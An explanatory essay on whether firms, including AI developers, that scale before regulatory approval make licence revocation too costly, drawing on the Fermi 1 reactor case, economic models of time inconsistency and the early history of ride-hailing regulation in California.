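# Scaling before approval: does early deployment by AI firms make revocation too costly for regulators?

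## What does it mean to build or launch before approval?

Companies in regulated industries often commit money, put up buildings or sign up customers before a regulator makes its final decision. Some hold a licence that the regulator can still revoke. Others have no licence, or work in a field where nobody is sure they need one. If such a company has grown large by the time the regulator decides, a refusal costs more and hurts more people than it would have at the start. The worry is that the regulator will then tolerate something it would have refused earlier. Ride-hailing, drones, self-driving cars and AI models have all raised this worry in recent years, and American judges were arguing about it in 1961 over a nuclear reactor.

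The U.S. Supreme Court's *Power Reactor Development Co. v. International Union* (1961) concerned a plant on the shore of Lake Erie, about 35 miles from Detroit. The builder, a consortium of utilities and manufacturers, wanted to try a fast breeder, a relatively new type of reactor that makes more nuclear fuel than it uses. In August 1956 the Atomic Energy Commission (AEC), then the regulator, gave the company a provisional permit to build the reactor. Before running it, the company would have to show that the final design was safe. The AEC's own safety advisers had been noncommittal at best about whether it could. Three labour unions objected that the AEC had to settle the safety question before construction. In 1960 an appeals court agreed with them, by two votes to one, and set aside the permit for what Time described as an $83 million plant, but the Supreme Court reversed that decision.

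Justice Brennan's majority opinion started from the steps Congress set out in the Atomic Energy Act of 1954: a company gets a permit to build, builds, and then applies for a licence to operate. At the building stage, the AEC needed only reasonable assurance that a reactor of that general type could run safely at that site. The definitive safety finding could wait, and Brennan thought this made sense because reactor designs were changing quickly and engineers might solve some of the problems during construction.

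That left the unions' real complaint, that nobody could count on the AEC to ignore an enormous investment once the company had made it. Brennan answered that the AEC had no legal authority to consider the investment, as the company and the government both conceded, and that the Court would not assume the AEC would exceed its powers. The company was building "at its own risk" and might lose everything. Operating the reactor would require a full hazards report, a public report from the safety advisers and a hearing that the unions could attend, after which they could go back to court. Even then, the company could raise the reactor's power only in steps, with a public hearing at each.

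Justice Douglas, joined by Justice Black, dissented. Douglas wrote that once a company has finished the plant and spent millions, "the momentum is on the side of the applicant". He attributed that momentum partly to the wish to salvage the investment and partly to the regulator's own position, since "no agency wants to be the architect of a 'white elephant.'"

The two opinions mostly address different questions, since Brennan described what the commissioners were allowed to consider and Douglas predicted what they would do. A ban on weighing the investment is hard to enforce, because a commissioner who leans toward approval can read the safety evidence a little more generously, perhaps without noticing. But Douglas gave no example of a regulator yielding to pressure from an investment already made.

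In 1954 Congress heard two opposite objections to the gap between permit and licence, but kept it. Industry witnesses complained that a company could spend large sums on a reactor and then fail to get permission to run it, which would scare off investors. Economists call this exposure hold-up, meaning that a firm that has sunk its money is open to demands from whoever can stop the project. Senator Hubert Humphrey feared instead that the money already spent would put the AEC under pressure to grant the licence. He thought that pressure would be justified, so he wanted the question settled before the money was spent.

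### What became of the reactor

Construction continued during the court case. According to *Fermi*, a site history from the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), one of the AEC's successors, the company filled the main cooling system with sodium in December 1960, after the appeals court had ruled against the permit and six months before the Supreme Court reversed that ruling.

The AEC then licensed the plant, known as Fermi 1, in stages. The Advisory Committee on Reactor Safeguards, in its *Report on Enrico Fermi Atomic Power Plant (PRDC)* (1962), reviewed an application to run it at no more than 1 megawatt of heat, a tiny fraction of its capacity. The reactor first sustained a chain reaction in August 1963, and the AEC granted the high-power licence in December 1965. Ten months later, a zirconium plate that had come loose at the bottom of the vessel blocked the flow of sodium coolant, and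 two of the 105 fuel assemblies began to melt. Alarms went off, and the operators shut the reactor down by hand. Hanauer (1969), a letter from the advisory committee, dates the accident to 5 October 1966. The NRC records no abnormal release to the environment.

Repairs took almost four years. Cochran, Feiveson and von Hippel (2009), in *Fast Reactor Development in the United States*, report that a sodium explosion then delayed the restart until July 1970, and that in 1971 the plant produced 3.4% of what it could have at full power. In August 1972 the AEC refused to extend the operating licence, and operations ended that September.

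The Power Reactor Development Company's *Retirement of the Enrico Fermi Atomic Power Plant, Supplement 1* (1975) attributes the project's end to the company's inability to fully fund a new six-year fuel programme, rather than to the AEC's refusal. Cochran and colleagues also note that the company had declined to buy more uranium. So the AEC refused when there was little left to protect. Earlier, when refusal would have been expensive, it let the plant start, move to high power and restart after the melt. This fits Douglas's prediction, but it is also what would have happened if the reactor had met the AEC's standard each time, and one plant's history cannot show which explanation is right.

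### The terms, and three ways of going first

An authorization is official permission a firm needs before it may operate, sell or release something. Fermi 1 needed two, one to build and one to run. A conditional licence lasts only while the firm meets stated conditions. Revocation means withdrawing a permission or ordering a firm to stop something it is already doing. A suspension is a temporary revocation. The AEC declined to extend Fermi 1's licence rather than revoking it, which has much the same effect on an operator.

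A threat to revoke is credible if the regulator would still choose to carry it out when the time came. Douglas claimed, in effect, that a finished plant makes the threat less credible because it is a fait accompli, a situation that someone creates before the decision-maker has decided and that is costly to undo. That cost can come from sunk cost, which is money already spent that stopping will not recover, or from an installed base, which is the users, workers, businesses and agencies that already rely on a product. Fermi 1 had a great deal of sunk cost and, at 3.4% of its capacity, hardly any installed base. Not all of its cost was sunk, because Detroit Edison kept the turbine generator in service with steam from an oil-fired boiler. A popular phone app may have little sunk cost and a large installed base.

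People use "launching before approval" for at least three situations, and they put the regulator in quite different positions.

Sometimes a firm operates without a permission that the law clearly requires. The regulator then only has to enforce an existing rule, and the firm can hardly complain that it relied on anyone's promise. If the regulator does nothing, it probably lacks staff or political support, or privately thinks the rule is a bad one.

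In other cases no law addresses the activity, or lawyers disagree about what the law covers. The regulator then has to write a rule or win a lawsuit before it can stop the firm, which keeps growing in the meantime. Most releases of frontier models (the most capable general-purpose AI models of their time) before mid-2026 were of this kind. No US law required a developer to get approval before release, so these releases did not defy a regulator, and there was no licence to revoke. Whether a government could pull back a model already in use therefore stayed largely hypothetical until the withdrawal of Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 in June 2026.

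Finally, a firm may hold a conditional licence and expand as fast as the licence allows, or invest heavily on the assumption that the next stage will be approved. Fermi 1 is an example, and the company broke no rule. Such cases also test the credibility of conditions most directly, because the regulator has stated in advance what would make it withdraw permission, and other licence-holders can see whether it does.

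### Firms that plan to change the law

Some companies build their business plans around getting ahead of the law. Barry and Pollman (2016), in *Regulatory Entrepreneurship*, call a company a regulatory entrepreneur if it goes into a business whose plan relies significantly on getting the law changed. Ordinary corporate lobbying mostly protects a business that is already legal and profitable. Carmakers fought fuel-efficiency rules for decades, for example, but they did not start their companies expecting to repeal those rules. Tesla, by contrast, set out to sell cars directly to customers when many states allowed sales only through independent dealers. The term applies to a line of business rather than a whole company, so Google's self-driving cars count even though its search engine does not. Barry and Pollman admit that the boundary is a matter of degree.

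They remark that a regulatory entrepreneur does not need the law to change on paper, because a credible commitment by the regulator not to enforce it is just as good. This matters a good deal for revocation. On this view, a licence whose conditions nobody expects the regulator to enforce would be a success for the firm, even though the statute would be unchanged.

Barry and Pollman describe three newer tactics, alongside old-fashioned lobbying:

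- The firm enters the market first and asks forgiveness later, usually on a friendly reading of a law that predates its technology.
- It tries to grow "too big to ban" before officials can react, often by selling below cost or spending heavily on advertising.
- It turns its users into a political force, with petitions, emails to officials and door-knocking.

Uber is the main example in Pollman and Barry's *Regulatory Entrepreneurship*, but the fantasy-sports sites DraftKings and FanDuel are a shorter illustration of the same sequence. Each spent more than $100 million on television advertising and was signing up tens of thousands of users a day before New York's attorney general ordered them to stop in November 2015. DraftKings responded by citing its more than half a million customers in the state. FanDuel had gathered over 145,000 signatures on a petition within two weeks. According to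 Pollman and Barry's summary of the paper for an Oxford law blog, the companies paid millions to settle investigations and used their customers to help win laws that let them operate.

The tactics suit only firms that can add users quickly, reach them easily and appeal to a broad public. Ideally, that public includes both affluent customers, whose preferences tend to influence policy, and people with sympathetic reasons for needing the income. Airbnb had all of this in San Francisco in 2015, when a ballot measure would have tightened the limits on short-term rentals. Its $8.4 million campaign against the measure sent volunteers to more than 285,000 doors, and its television advertisements featured residents who rented out rooms to support elderly parents or pay for childcare. Voters rejected the measure by ten percentage points.

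The particular law matters as much as the business. A well-funded firm can absorb fines, but prison is a stronger deterrent. In some states running an unlicensed money-transfer business is a felony, and Barry and Pollman think this has made mobile-payment companies more cautious. City and state rules are easier to challenge than national ones, because a firm can choose where to fight first and can survive losing in some places. Elected officials are easier to influence than federal judges, who hold their posts for life. Start-ups also have an advantage over established companies, because they have no profitable older business to put at risk and their investors will tolerate years of losses.

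A breeder reactor passes almost none of these tests. It takes years to build, has no popular following, and is licensed by a national agency. Douglas still expected momentum, so the two accounts describe different pressures. In the Fermi 1 case, the pressure would come from money already spent on construction and from officials who do not want to take responsibility for a failure, while in Barry and Pollman's cases it comes from voters. A company could create either pressure without the other, and a remedy for one may not reduce the other.

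### Five questions, and the firms nobody remembers

Anecdotes about bold companies and timid regulators are easy to collect. Comparing them takes the same questions each time.

1. Did the regulator have the power to revoke? If it did not, its inaction shows nothing about its nerve.
2. How large was the firm by then? That means both the money sunk and the people relying on the product.
3. Did the regulator use the power? A suspension or a cap on growth counts as partial use.
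4. Who bore the cost? If the regulator acts, it may be shareholders, workers or customers. If it holds back, the people whom the rule was meant to protect carry the risk. At Fermi 1 the company put the bill for retiring the plant at $6.94 million, excluding later surveillance, and the AEC agreed to take the fuel.
5. Did the terms change? A regulator can leave a licence in force and loosen its conditions until the firm complies, and a simple count of revocations would miss that.

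Another problem is that people mostly ask about well-known cases. Uber and Airbnb are famous, but few people have heard of a start-up that closed after getting a stern letter in its third month. Barry and Pollman do discuss failures, including Napster, the music-sharing service, and Aereo, which streamed broadcast television. Both went bankrupt after losing in federal court, but they had lasted long enough to become national news.

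Suppose that 100 firms launch early, regulators stop 80 of them within a few months, and the other 20 grow large. Later the regulators shut down two of those. They have then stopped 82 of the 100 firms, but someone who looks only at the large ones will see that 10% were stopped and may conclude that launching early usually works. Even if we count every firm, the fact that regulators stopped 80% of firms while they were small and only 10% of those that grew large would not prove that size protected the survivors. Regulators may have gone after the most dangerous firms first and left the rest alone for good reasons. Cases in which serious problems came to light after a firm had grown are better evidence of whether size protects firms.

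The same caution applies to Fermi 1. By 1961 the AEC had issued nine provisional construction permits for developmental power reactors, according to the Supreme Court. Fermi 1 stands out because it had a landmark lawsuit, a partial meltdown and a book about it, *We Almost Lost Detroit*. A fair test of Douglas's prediction would follow all nine and compare how often the AEC refused to let a finished reactor run with how often it should have.

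## Why would a regulator that can revoke a licence decline to do so?

Justice Douglas expected the Atomic Energy Commission to give way over Fermi 1 partly because officials hate to be responsible for a failure. Economists have made a similar prediction without assuming anything unflattering about officials. Revoking a licence causes losses, mostly for people other than the regulator. Both these losses and the harm the firm can do grow with the firm's size, so whether a large firm is safer from revocation than a small one depends on which grows faster.

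### Who loses when a licence goes

Revoking a licence takes the product away from users, and the harm depends on whether they have alternatives. Rivals can absorb the customers of a firm with 2% of the market in days, but they may not have the capacity to replace a firm with 60%, so some users would pay more and others would go without. Scale matters for workers too, because a city can find new jobs for fifty drivers much more easily than for five thousand. Users and workers can also vote, and the companies that Barry and Pollman studied used this to their advantage.

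Other businesses come to depend on the product too. Farhi and Tirole (2012) model bank rescues in *Collective Moral Hazard, Maturity Mismatch, and Systemic Bailouts*, and count the companies that borrow from a troubled bank, and those companies' employees, among the people harmed. If thousands of firms have built an AI model into their software, they and their employees depend on it in a similar way.

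Dependence can also weaken enforcement by reducing the evidence that reaches the regulator. *Scaling, Lock-In, and Proxy Compliance* (Burnat and Davidson, 2026) models this effect for organizations that buy AI systems. A customer that can leave, or can credibly demand compensation, has a reason to watch for faults. Once leaving becomes expensive, the customer has less use for evidence of a fault and so looks less hard for it. The regulator then gets less evidence, and the vendor, facing a smaller expected penalty, spends less on preventing harm. In the paper's worked example, the probability of harm is 0.37 when switching is very costly and 0.27 when customers can switch fairly easily. The vendor meets the visible paperwork requirement in both cases. Scale is not a variable in the model, so the link from size to lock-in is an extra assumption, though a plausible one. If the mechanism is real,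 a regulator may never weigh the consequences of revocation because it lacks the evidence to consider revoking the licence.

Investors are a trickier case because the money they have already sunk is gone whether or not the regulator revokes, so strictly it should not affect the decision. Revocation does destroy the income the asset would still have earned, less what the owner could get by selling it. It may also deter future investors. Blackman and Zeckhauser (1992), writing about American utilities in *Fragile Commitments and the Regulatory Process*, think the continuing need for new investment has done more than anything else to make regulators keep their promises. A regulator that wants new power stations built therefore has a reason to be lenient with the owners of existing ones.

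A licence-holder also has legal protections. In the United States, Blackman and Zeckhauser note, the Constitution prevents a regulator from taking a utility's property without compensation. A firm that has relied on a licence to build its business can ask for a hearing and then go to court, and a large firm can afford to litigate for longer.

Governments become customers as well. Revoking a licence directly disrupts the work of any ministry that relies on the product, and that ministry may have more influence over the regulator than any member of the public does. *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (2025) describes AI companies increasingly presenting themselves as essential to national security. More generally, governments cannot credibly promise not to bail out a critical sector, according to *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (2025).

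The last reason is rivalry between jurisdictions, since a country that revokes a licence may hand a market or a strategic advantage to one that does not. *Mutually Assured Deregulation* quotes Mark Zuckerberg's talking points for a 2018 Senate hearing, which called American technology companies a "key asset for America" and warned that breaking up Facebook would strengthen Chinese companies. Facebook had reason to make this argument whether or not it was true, so the quotation is evidence only of how the company lobbied.

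Some of these costs grow roughly in proportion to the firm's size, since twice as many users lose about twice as much. Others grow faster, and the claim that scale protects a firm depends entirely on these. Displaced users compete for the same spare capacity and displaced workers for the same vacancies, so each person loses more when more people are displaced. Political pressure can also grow faster than the number of users, since a few thousand angry users are only a nuisance to a mayor but a few hundred thousand can decide an election.

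### A worked example

Take a firm that operates at scale K, which could stand for thousands of vehicles or millions of users. After it has expanded, the regulator learns how much harm, h, each unit does. If the firm continues, total harm is hK. If the regulator revokes, the public loses the ordinary benefit of the product, bK, and also bears a disruption cost, cK². The squared term stands for the costs that grow faster than the firm. The regulator revokes only if

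hK > bK + cK²

Dividing by K gives h > b + cK, so the regulator revokes only if K is below (h − b)/c.

Suppose bad news means that each unit does harm h = 5, with b = 1 and c = 0.5. The limit on K is then 8. At K = 6, harm is 30 and stopping costs 6 + 18 = 24, so the regulator revokes. At K = 10, harm is 50 and stopping costs 10 + 50 = 60, so it does not, even though each unit does the same harm.

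The regulator would still stop the larger firm if the harm were great enough. It tolerates harm per unit of up to b + cK, which is 4 at a scale of 6 and 6 at a scale of 10. If harm per unit were higher, say h = 9, the scale needed to avoid revocation would rise to 16, and the regulator would stop both firms.

If every cost of stopping a firm were proportional to its size K, scale would not affect the decision to revoke. Replacing cK² with cK reduces the condition for revocation to h > b + c, or 5 > 1.5, which does not depend on K. A firm ten times the size would do ten times the harm and cost ten times as much to stop. If harm grew faster than the cost of stopping, as it might when a failure in one place spreads to others, growth would make revocation more likely. The claim that a firm is too big to ban therefore depends on these growth rates, which the people making it have usually not measured.

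The firm can work this out before it expands. Suppose it spends 1 per unit, and earns 1.5 per unit if the regulator lets it continue and nothing otherwise. Bad news arrives with probability 0.5. Spending another 0.2 per unit on safety cuts that probability to 0.1.

At K = 6, the regulator revokes the licence after bad news. A firm that skips the safety spending pays 6 for a 50% chance of earning 9, so it loses 1.5 on average. With the safety spending, it pays 7.2 for a 90% chance of earning 9, so it gains 0.9 on average. At K = 10, the regulator will not revoke the licence, so the firm earns 15 for certain, a net gain of 5 without the safety spending and 3 with it.

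| | K = 6 | K = 10 |
|---|---|---|
| Harm after bad news | 30 | 50 |
| Cost of stopping | 24 | 60 |
| Regulator's choice after bad news | Revokes | Does not revoke |
| Firm's average profit, no safety spending | −1.5 | 5 |
| Firm's average profit, with safety spending | 0.9 | 3 |

So scaling past the limit removes the firm's reason to spend on safety. The firm also has a reason to scale past the limit, because the best average profit it can make jumps from about 1.2 just below a scale of 8 to about 4 just above it. It would pay up to 2.8 in advertising or below-cost prices to cross the limit, which is roughly what Barry and Pollman saw companies doing.

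The example is stark because the firm knows exactly where the limit is. Suppose instead that a firm at K = 10 sees a chance p that the regulator would revoke after bad news. Its average profit is 5 − 7.5p without safety spending and 3 − 1.5p with it. Safety spending is more profitable whenever p is above one third, so in this example even a regulator that would revoke only half the time would make the firm spend on safety.

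### The rule beforehand and the choice afterwards

At K = 10 the regulator spares the firm after bad news because the public would lose 60 if it revoked the licence and 50 if it didn't. If the regulator could have bound itself, before the firm expanded, to revoke after bad news at any scale, the firm would lose 2.5 on average without safety spending and gain 1.5 with it, so it would spend the money. Bad news would then come one time in ten instead of one time in two. On average the public would lose 6 (a tenth of 60) instead of 25 (half of 50), while the firm would earn 3.5 less. When bad news did come, however, the regulator would wish it were free to spare the firm, because revoking would still be worse for the public at that point.

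Economists use the term "time inconsistency" for this gap between the best rule beforehand and the preferred choice afterwards. The classic treatment is Kydland and Prescott's *Rules Rather than Discretion* (1977). In its simplest case, the government sets a policy and people make decisions in each of two periods, and everyone agrees on what counts as a good outcome. People's decisions in the first period depend partly on the policy they expect in the second.

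A government that waits until the second period to choose its policy will take first-period decisions as given, since people have already made them. A government that could fix both policies at the start would also count the effect of the second-period policy on first-period decisions, multiplied by how much those decisions matter to society. The two methods give the same answer only if this product is zero, either because the later policy doesn't influence earlier decisions or because those decisions don't affect the outcome.

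Kydland and Prescott illustrate this with a flood plain. Suppose society would prefer that nobody build houses there, but once houses exist, dams and levees are worth their considerable cost. If people believed the government would never build the levees, they would live elsewhere. But they expect it to protect them, so they build houses unless the law forbids it, and the army's engineers then build the levees. The government makes the best available decision at each step and still ends up with the outcome it wanted to avoid.

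Even a regulator that takes the whole future into account, as the government does in Kydland and Prescott's model, may decline to revoke a licence. When it decides, nothing makes it consider how people's expectations of leniency shaped what they did earlier. A wiser or more patient regulator would face the same problem, and so would one that no firm had ever lobbied.

One response is to decide by rule. The St. Louis Fed's *Rules vs. Discretion* separates rules that require the same action in all circumstances, such as "no flood relief, period", from rules that specify in advance how the response will vary with circumstances. A conditional licence is a rule of the second kind. A regulator can still be tempted to waive the written conditions, however. In the model of technology regulation in *Technology Speed Limits* (2026), the regulator may lose its incentive to follow through as the technology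 advances.

### Why a firm fights harder to keep a rule than to get it

In Kydland and Prescott's model, the government wants what is best for everyone. Officials who respond to lobbying have another reason not to revoke a licence. *Policy Persistence* (Coate and Morris, 1995), a working paper later published in the *American Economic Review* (1999), explains where that reason comes from.

Coate and Morris argue that a policy persists because a firm has spent money to take advantage of it. The usual explanation, that a policy creates an interest group which then defends it, leaves out what changed after the policy was adopted. A group strong enough to keep a policy should have been strong enough to get it in the first place.

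To illustrate with invented numbers that fit their assumptions, suppose a firm earns 10 in its present business and could earn 14 in another under a favourable rule, and that switching costs 2 each way. Before the firm switches, the rule is worth 2 to it (14 − 2 − 10). After it has switched, the rule is worth 6, since without it the firm would pay 2 to return to its old business and be left with 8 instead of 14. The difference is twice the switching cost, because the firm has already paid to move once and would have to pay again to return.

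The politician also becomes cheaper to persuade. Suppose the rule wastes 8 units of society's wealth, not counting switching costs. Before the switch, adopting the rule wastes 10, because the firm also pays 2 to move. After the switch, keeping the rule wastes only 6 compared with dropping it, because dropping it would make the firm pay 2 to move back. A politician who will give up 2 units of public wealth for each unit of campaign money therefore wants 5 units to adopt the rule but only 3 to keep it. The rule is worth 2 to the firm before the switch and 6 after it, so the firm would pay to keep the rule but not to have it adopted.

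If the favourable rule is a licence, a firm that could never have won a permanent licence by lobbying may still be able to lobby to keep a provisional one. The effect disappears if switching is free. A testable implication is that policies should last longer where firms have sunk more money in response to them.

The theory needs strong assumptions. The politician has to care about both public wealth and campaign money, because one who cared only about public wealth would never enact the rule and one who cared only about money always would. Voters must not respond to the rule by electing someone stricter. The most important assumption is that only the firm lobbies, since Coate and Morris admit that wasteful policies would not survive in their model if citizens organized and made offers of their own. In practice, new firms often have organized opponents, such as taxi owners or hotel chains,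 who can afford lobbyists too.

### Many firms taking the same risk

A firm can also be protected when many other firms have taken the same risk. Farhi and Tirole study banks that fund long-term lending with short-term borrowing, which is profitable until a shock comes and they cannot renew their loans. The central bank can help them by cutting interest rates, but a cut affects the whole economy, including people with no connection to the troubled banks. Some of that damage is the same however many banks need help, so the central bank will accept it to save most of the industry but not to save a few banks.

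Each bank can anticipate this. Taking the risk is fairly safe when the other banks take it too, and a cautious bank then gives up profit for nothing, but taking it alone is foolish because no rescue will follow. Banks in the model even choose to fail at the same time if they can, which is the opposite of standard finance advice. Farhi and Tirole conclude that in the financial crisis of 2007–09 the authorities had few options when "confronted with the fait accompli", and that they should have limited the risk beforehand.

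The same can happen with licences if, in the worked example, five firms, each at a scale of 2, breach the same condition. The regulator would revoke the licence of any one firm alone, because it would do harm of 10 and cost 4 to stop. But if all five have to stop together, their combined scale is 10. The harm is then 50 and the cost of stopping them is 60, as with the single large firm, so the regulator would not revoke. Breaking up a large firm would therefore not restore the threat of revocation if the pieces went on taking the same risk. Farhi and Tirole make much the same point about banks.

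Unlike an interest rate cut, which reaches every bank, a regulator can revoke one firm's licence and leave the other four in place. Stopping one of the five firms still costs only 4 and prevents harm of 10. If the regulator revoked only the worst offender's licence, no firm would want to be the worst. But it would have to explain why four firms guilty of the same breach kept their licences, and a court might not accept the explanation. Even so, Farhi and Tirole's result is probably weaker for licences than for banks.

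### Is sparing the firm a mistake?

Whether the regulator is right to spare the firm depends on what cK² represents. If it is a real loss to users, such as patients going without treatment, then stopping the firm at K = 10 does more damage than letting it continue, so sparing it is right at that point. Any mistake came earlier, when the regulator let the firm reach a scale of 10 before anyone knew h. If the term is only political pressure on the regulator, stopping the firm does 10 of real damage and prevents 50 of harm. The pressure then distorts the decision, and sparing the firm leaves the public 40 worse off.

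Most cases will involve both real disruption and pressure on the regulator. Suppose half of the disruption cost is real. The true cost of stopping at K = 10 is then 35, so the regulator should revoke the licence. After bad news, it should revoke for any firm smaller than 16, but it will do so only for firms smaller than 8. Separating real disruption from pressure is hard because a threatened firm will describe all of the disruption as real. The best evidence comes from cases where a regulator did withdraw a product. If users found substitutes within a few weeks, most of the warnings about disruption were pressure.

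A regulator can also have a good reason, unrelated to lobbying, to leave a licence in place. Zhao and Kling (2000), in *Policy Persistence in Environmental Regulation*, study emission standards when the damage from pollution is uncertain and changing the standard is costly. Under these conditions, a forward-looking policymaker will often make smaller changes, or none. Similarly, a regulator that doesn't revoke a licence after mildly bad news may be avoiding the cost of a change it might soon have to reverse.

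The choice between revoking everything and doing nothing also comes partly from how the example is set up. If the disruption cost depends on how much the regulator withdraws at one time, the regulator can reduce it by withdrawing the product in stages. Stopping 10 units at once costs 60. Stopping 4, then another 4, then the last 2 costs 28: 10 in lost benefits and 8 + 8 + 2 in disruption. Some harm continues in the meantime, and the firm keeps some of its revenue, which weakens the deterrent. But a regulator might well phase out a product that it would never ban overnight, and people who say that a firm is too big to ban usually mean an overnight ban.

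A regulator could also leave the large firm alone and regulate its customers, but this can reduce safety. *The Backfiring Effect of Weak AI Safety Regulation* (Laufer, Kleinberg and Heidari, 2025) models a developer that makes a general-purpose AI model and specialists that adapt it for particular uses. A weak safety standard that covers only the specialists can leave the final product less safe than no standard at all, because the developer cuts its own safety work, knowing that the specialists will have to make up the difference. Suitable standards for both can make the product safer and leave both better off. Laufer and colleagues assume strict penalties throughout, so their result does not cover a regulator that might not impose them.

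### Hold-up, in both directions

Utilities illustrate hold-up, the danger that industry witnesses raised with Congress in 1954. Once a utility has built a power station, it cannot move it and will keep running it at any price that covers fuel and wages. The regulator can therefore refuse to let the utility recover the cost of construction, and consumers will still get their electricity. Kydland and Prescott describe a similar problem with patents. Once an invention exists, the efficient policy is to deny a patent and let everyone copy it, but inventors who expected that would invent less.

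American utility regulators gave in to this temptation often enough to worry Blackman and Zeckhauser. In the 1970s and 1980s, regulators ruled that utilities had spent imprudently on some nuclear plants and did not let them pass those costs on to customers. The US Department of Energy estimated in 1987 that utilities had lost $2–3 billion this way, and expected the total to reach $5–6 billion once regulators had reviewed the unfinished plants. The higher figure would be about 6% of what utilities invested in nuclear plants between 1974 and 1987.

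So huge sunk investments did not deter these regulators. But they were taking money from the owners while the plants could keep running, which avoids most of the disruption that deters regulators from revoking a licence. A firm that is too large to shut down may still be easy to fine or force to cut prices. These penalties do harm later, when investors who expect them refuse to fund the next plant or demand a higher return.

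The same exposure can make a firm behave better. In the worked example, while the threat of revocation is credible, safety spending improves the firm's average result by 0.4 per unit, which is 2.4 at K = 6 and would be 4 at K = 10. A bigger firm has more to lose, and so more reason to comply, until it is so large that the threat stops being credible. Past that point, safety spending lowers its average result by 0.2 per unit.

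Whether the prospect of losing future profits makes a firm careful also depends on what is most likely to bankrupt it. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* describes work by Mary Evans and Scott Gilpatric on firms whose owners would lose their future profits in a bankruptcy. Such a firm may take more care than is efficient when accident costs are the main danger, but it takes too little when the main danger is weak profits, because spending on care brings bankruptcy closer. A start-up that is burning cash to outgrow its rivals looks more like the firm with weak profits, so having a great deal at stake may not make it careful.

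Firms can also use hold-up against the regulator. Gersbach and Glazer (1999), in *Markets and Regulatory Hold-Up Problems*, consider rules that work only if firms first make irreversible investments, such as equipment that makes it cheaper to cut pollution. By not investing, a firm can keep compliance so expensive that the regulator drops the rule. An emissions tax alone may not solve this. Tradeable permits can, because they allow an outcome in which every firm invests and the government goes ahead with the rule, even if nobody trades a permit. Breitscheidel and Gersbach (2005), in *Self-Financing Environmental Mechanisms*, address the same problem by combining taxes with subsidies. They find that when a few firms compete, announcing the subsidy rate in advance seems to work better than announcing the tax rate.

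In Gersbach and Glazer's model, a firm gains leverage by investing too little in compliance. A firm that scales early gains leverage by investing heavily in expansion, but it can also underinvest in compliance. It can spend its money on growth, postpone buying safety equipment, and then tell the regulator that a business of its size cannot afford to meet the condition. Their result is therefore not evidence that firms with more at stake comply more.

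### A simulation with AI models

Most of this theory is older than today's AI models. *Sequential LLM Release Facilitates Manipulation in Regulated Markets* (Shapira, Tennenholtz and Reichart, 2026) uses data from such models to test the related idea that releasing a technology can change which rules a regulator should choose.

In their set-up, two traders, Alice and Bob, each pick an AI model to bargain, negotiate or persuade on their behalf. A regulator chooses the rules of the market, such as the number of rounds, whether the models can exchange free-form messages, and how much each side knows about the other. It picks the rules that give the fairest result, or in other runs the most efficient one, given the models available. When a new model becomes available, the regulator chooses again. The payoffs come from GLEE, an existing collection of about 80,000 simulated games between 13 models.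 Shapira and colleagues went through every possible set of those models and compared the outcomes before and after more than 50,000 releases.

After 43% to 53% of releases, depending on the type of game and the regulator's aim, the old rules were no longer the best ones. A release could lead the regulator to change the rules even if nobody used the new model. In one bargaining example, the original rules gave a fairness score of 1.00, with payoffs of 0.49 for Alice and 0.50 for Bob. Alice then released a new model. Under the old rules she would have used it and fairness would have fallen to 0.976, so the regulator switched to rules that scored 0.990. Neither trader used the new model under those rules, but Alice now got 0.52 and Bob 0.46. Shapira and colleagues call this the Poisoned Apple effect. It accounted for up to about three in ten of the cases in which a release helped one trader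 and hurt the other.

Giving the regulator the power to ban one model made the effect more common. Its share of those cases rose from 25.0% to 40.6% in bargaining games with a regulator that wanted fairness, and from 12.8% to 23.3% in the equivalent negotiation games. Sometimes the regulator's best response was to ban a model other than the new one and change the market rules as well, which gave a release more ways to shift the outcome. Once the regulator could ban many models, the effect became less common.

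These results support one step in the argument about early launches, that a release can change the regulator's best choice, but they do not test whether scale protects a firm. In the simulation, the regulator sets market rules, which it can change without penalty, and has no licence to revoke. No users come to depend on a model either, so nothing corresponds to cK². The models, such as GPT-4o and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, are also old.

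A more basic limitation is that Shapira and colleagues do not model the decision to release. Time inconsistency arises because firms anticipate what the regulator will do, but no developer in the simulation anticipates anything. In the bargaining example, a regulator that stuck to its original rules would have had to accept a fairness score of 0.976 instead of 0.990. That loss might be worth accepting to discourage the next such release, but the simulation cannot show whether it is, because the releases happen regardless of what the regulator does.

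## Did ride-hailing firms become too large to ban?

Uber is probably the firm people most often call too big to ban, but regulators first told it to stop when it was tiny. In October 2010 the company, then named UberCab, operated only in San Francisco and, according to VentureBeat, had recently raised $1.25 million. Its app summoned limousines whose drivers already held state licences. The city's transport agency and the California Public Utilities Commission (CPUC), which regulates limousines for the state, both sent cease-and-desist letters. They objected, among other things, that the company had no carrier permit and charged by the mile. The company dropped "Cab" from its name, left the app running and opened talks. mikerowan's *Let UberCab be Uber*, an online petition, urged people to speak up for it. Two years later Uber was in nearly a dozen cities.

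### Orders that California did not enforce

Two other San Francisco start-ups, Lyft and Sidecar, went further in 2012. Their drivers were ordinary people using their own cars, without taxi permits or limousine licences. In August the CPUC sent both companies letters telling them to stop, but both kept operating. Lyft's co-founder argued that the rules for professional carriers did not cover a network of "community members", while Sidecar described its fares as donations to volunteer drivers. In October, when Lyft had just over 200 drivers, Claims Journal (2012) reported that the regulators had been reluctant to back the letters with fines.

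Two hundred drivers were too few to count as an installed base, and San Francisco had managed without them a few months earlier. The difficulty of taking a popular service away from a large public therefore does not explain why the CPUC held back at that stage.

In November the CPUC fined Lyft, Sidecar and Uber $20,000 each for violations that were serious for a transport business. The companies had filed no proof of liability insurance or workers' compensation cover, and had not enrolled drivers in the state's drug-testing programme (CPUC, 2012). Five weeks later the CPUC began writing new rules, and in 2013 it signed settlements that let all three companies operate until the rules were ready.

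Uber had meanwhile started UberX, its own service with private cars. *How Ridesourcing went from 'Rogue' to Mainstream in San Francisco* (Flores Dewey and Rayle, 2016) describes this as a reaction to its rivals, who had ignored the stop orders without much consequence. So by letting two small firms continue, the regulators drew in a third, which had until then used only licensed drivers. The regulators lost credibility, as the theory predicts, before any of the firms was big.

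The CPUC issued the new rules in September 2013, in its *Decision Adopting Rules and Regulations to Protect Public Safety*. The commission first addressed the companies' claims that it had no power over them. Uber had argued that it was a software company, and that its app no more made it a carrier than an app for tracking power use had made Google an electricity utility. The commission replied that Uber collected the passenger's fare and kept a share. It answered the argument about donations by citing a 1965 ruling on a skating-rink owner who wanted to drive customers to the rink. Under that ruling, even a free ride counted as paid transport if it benefited the business.

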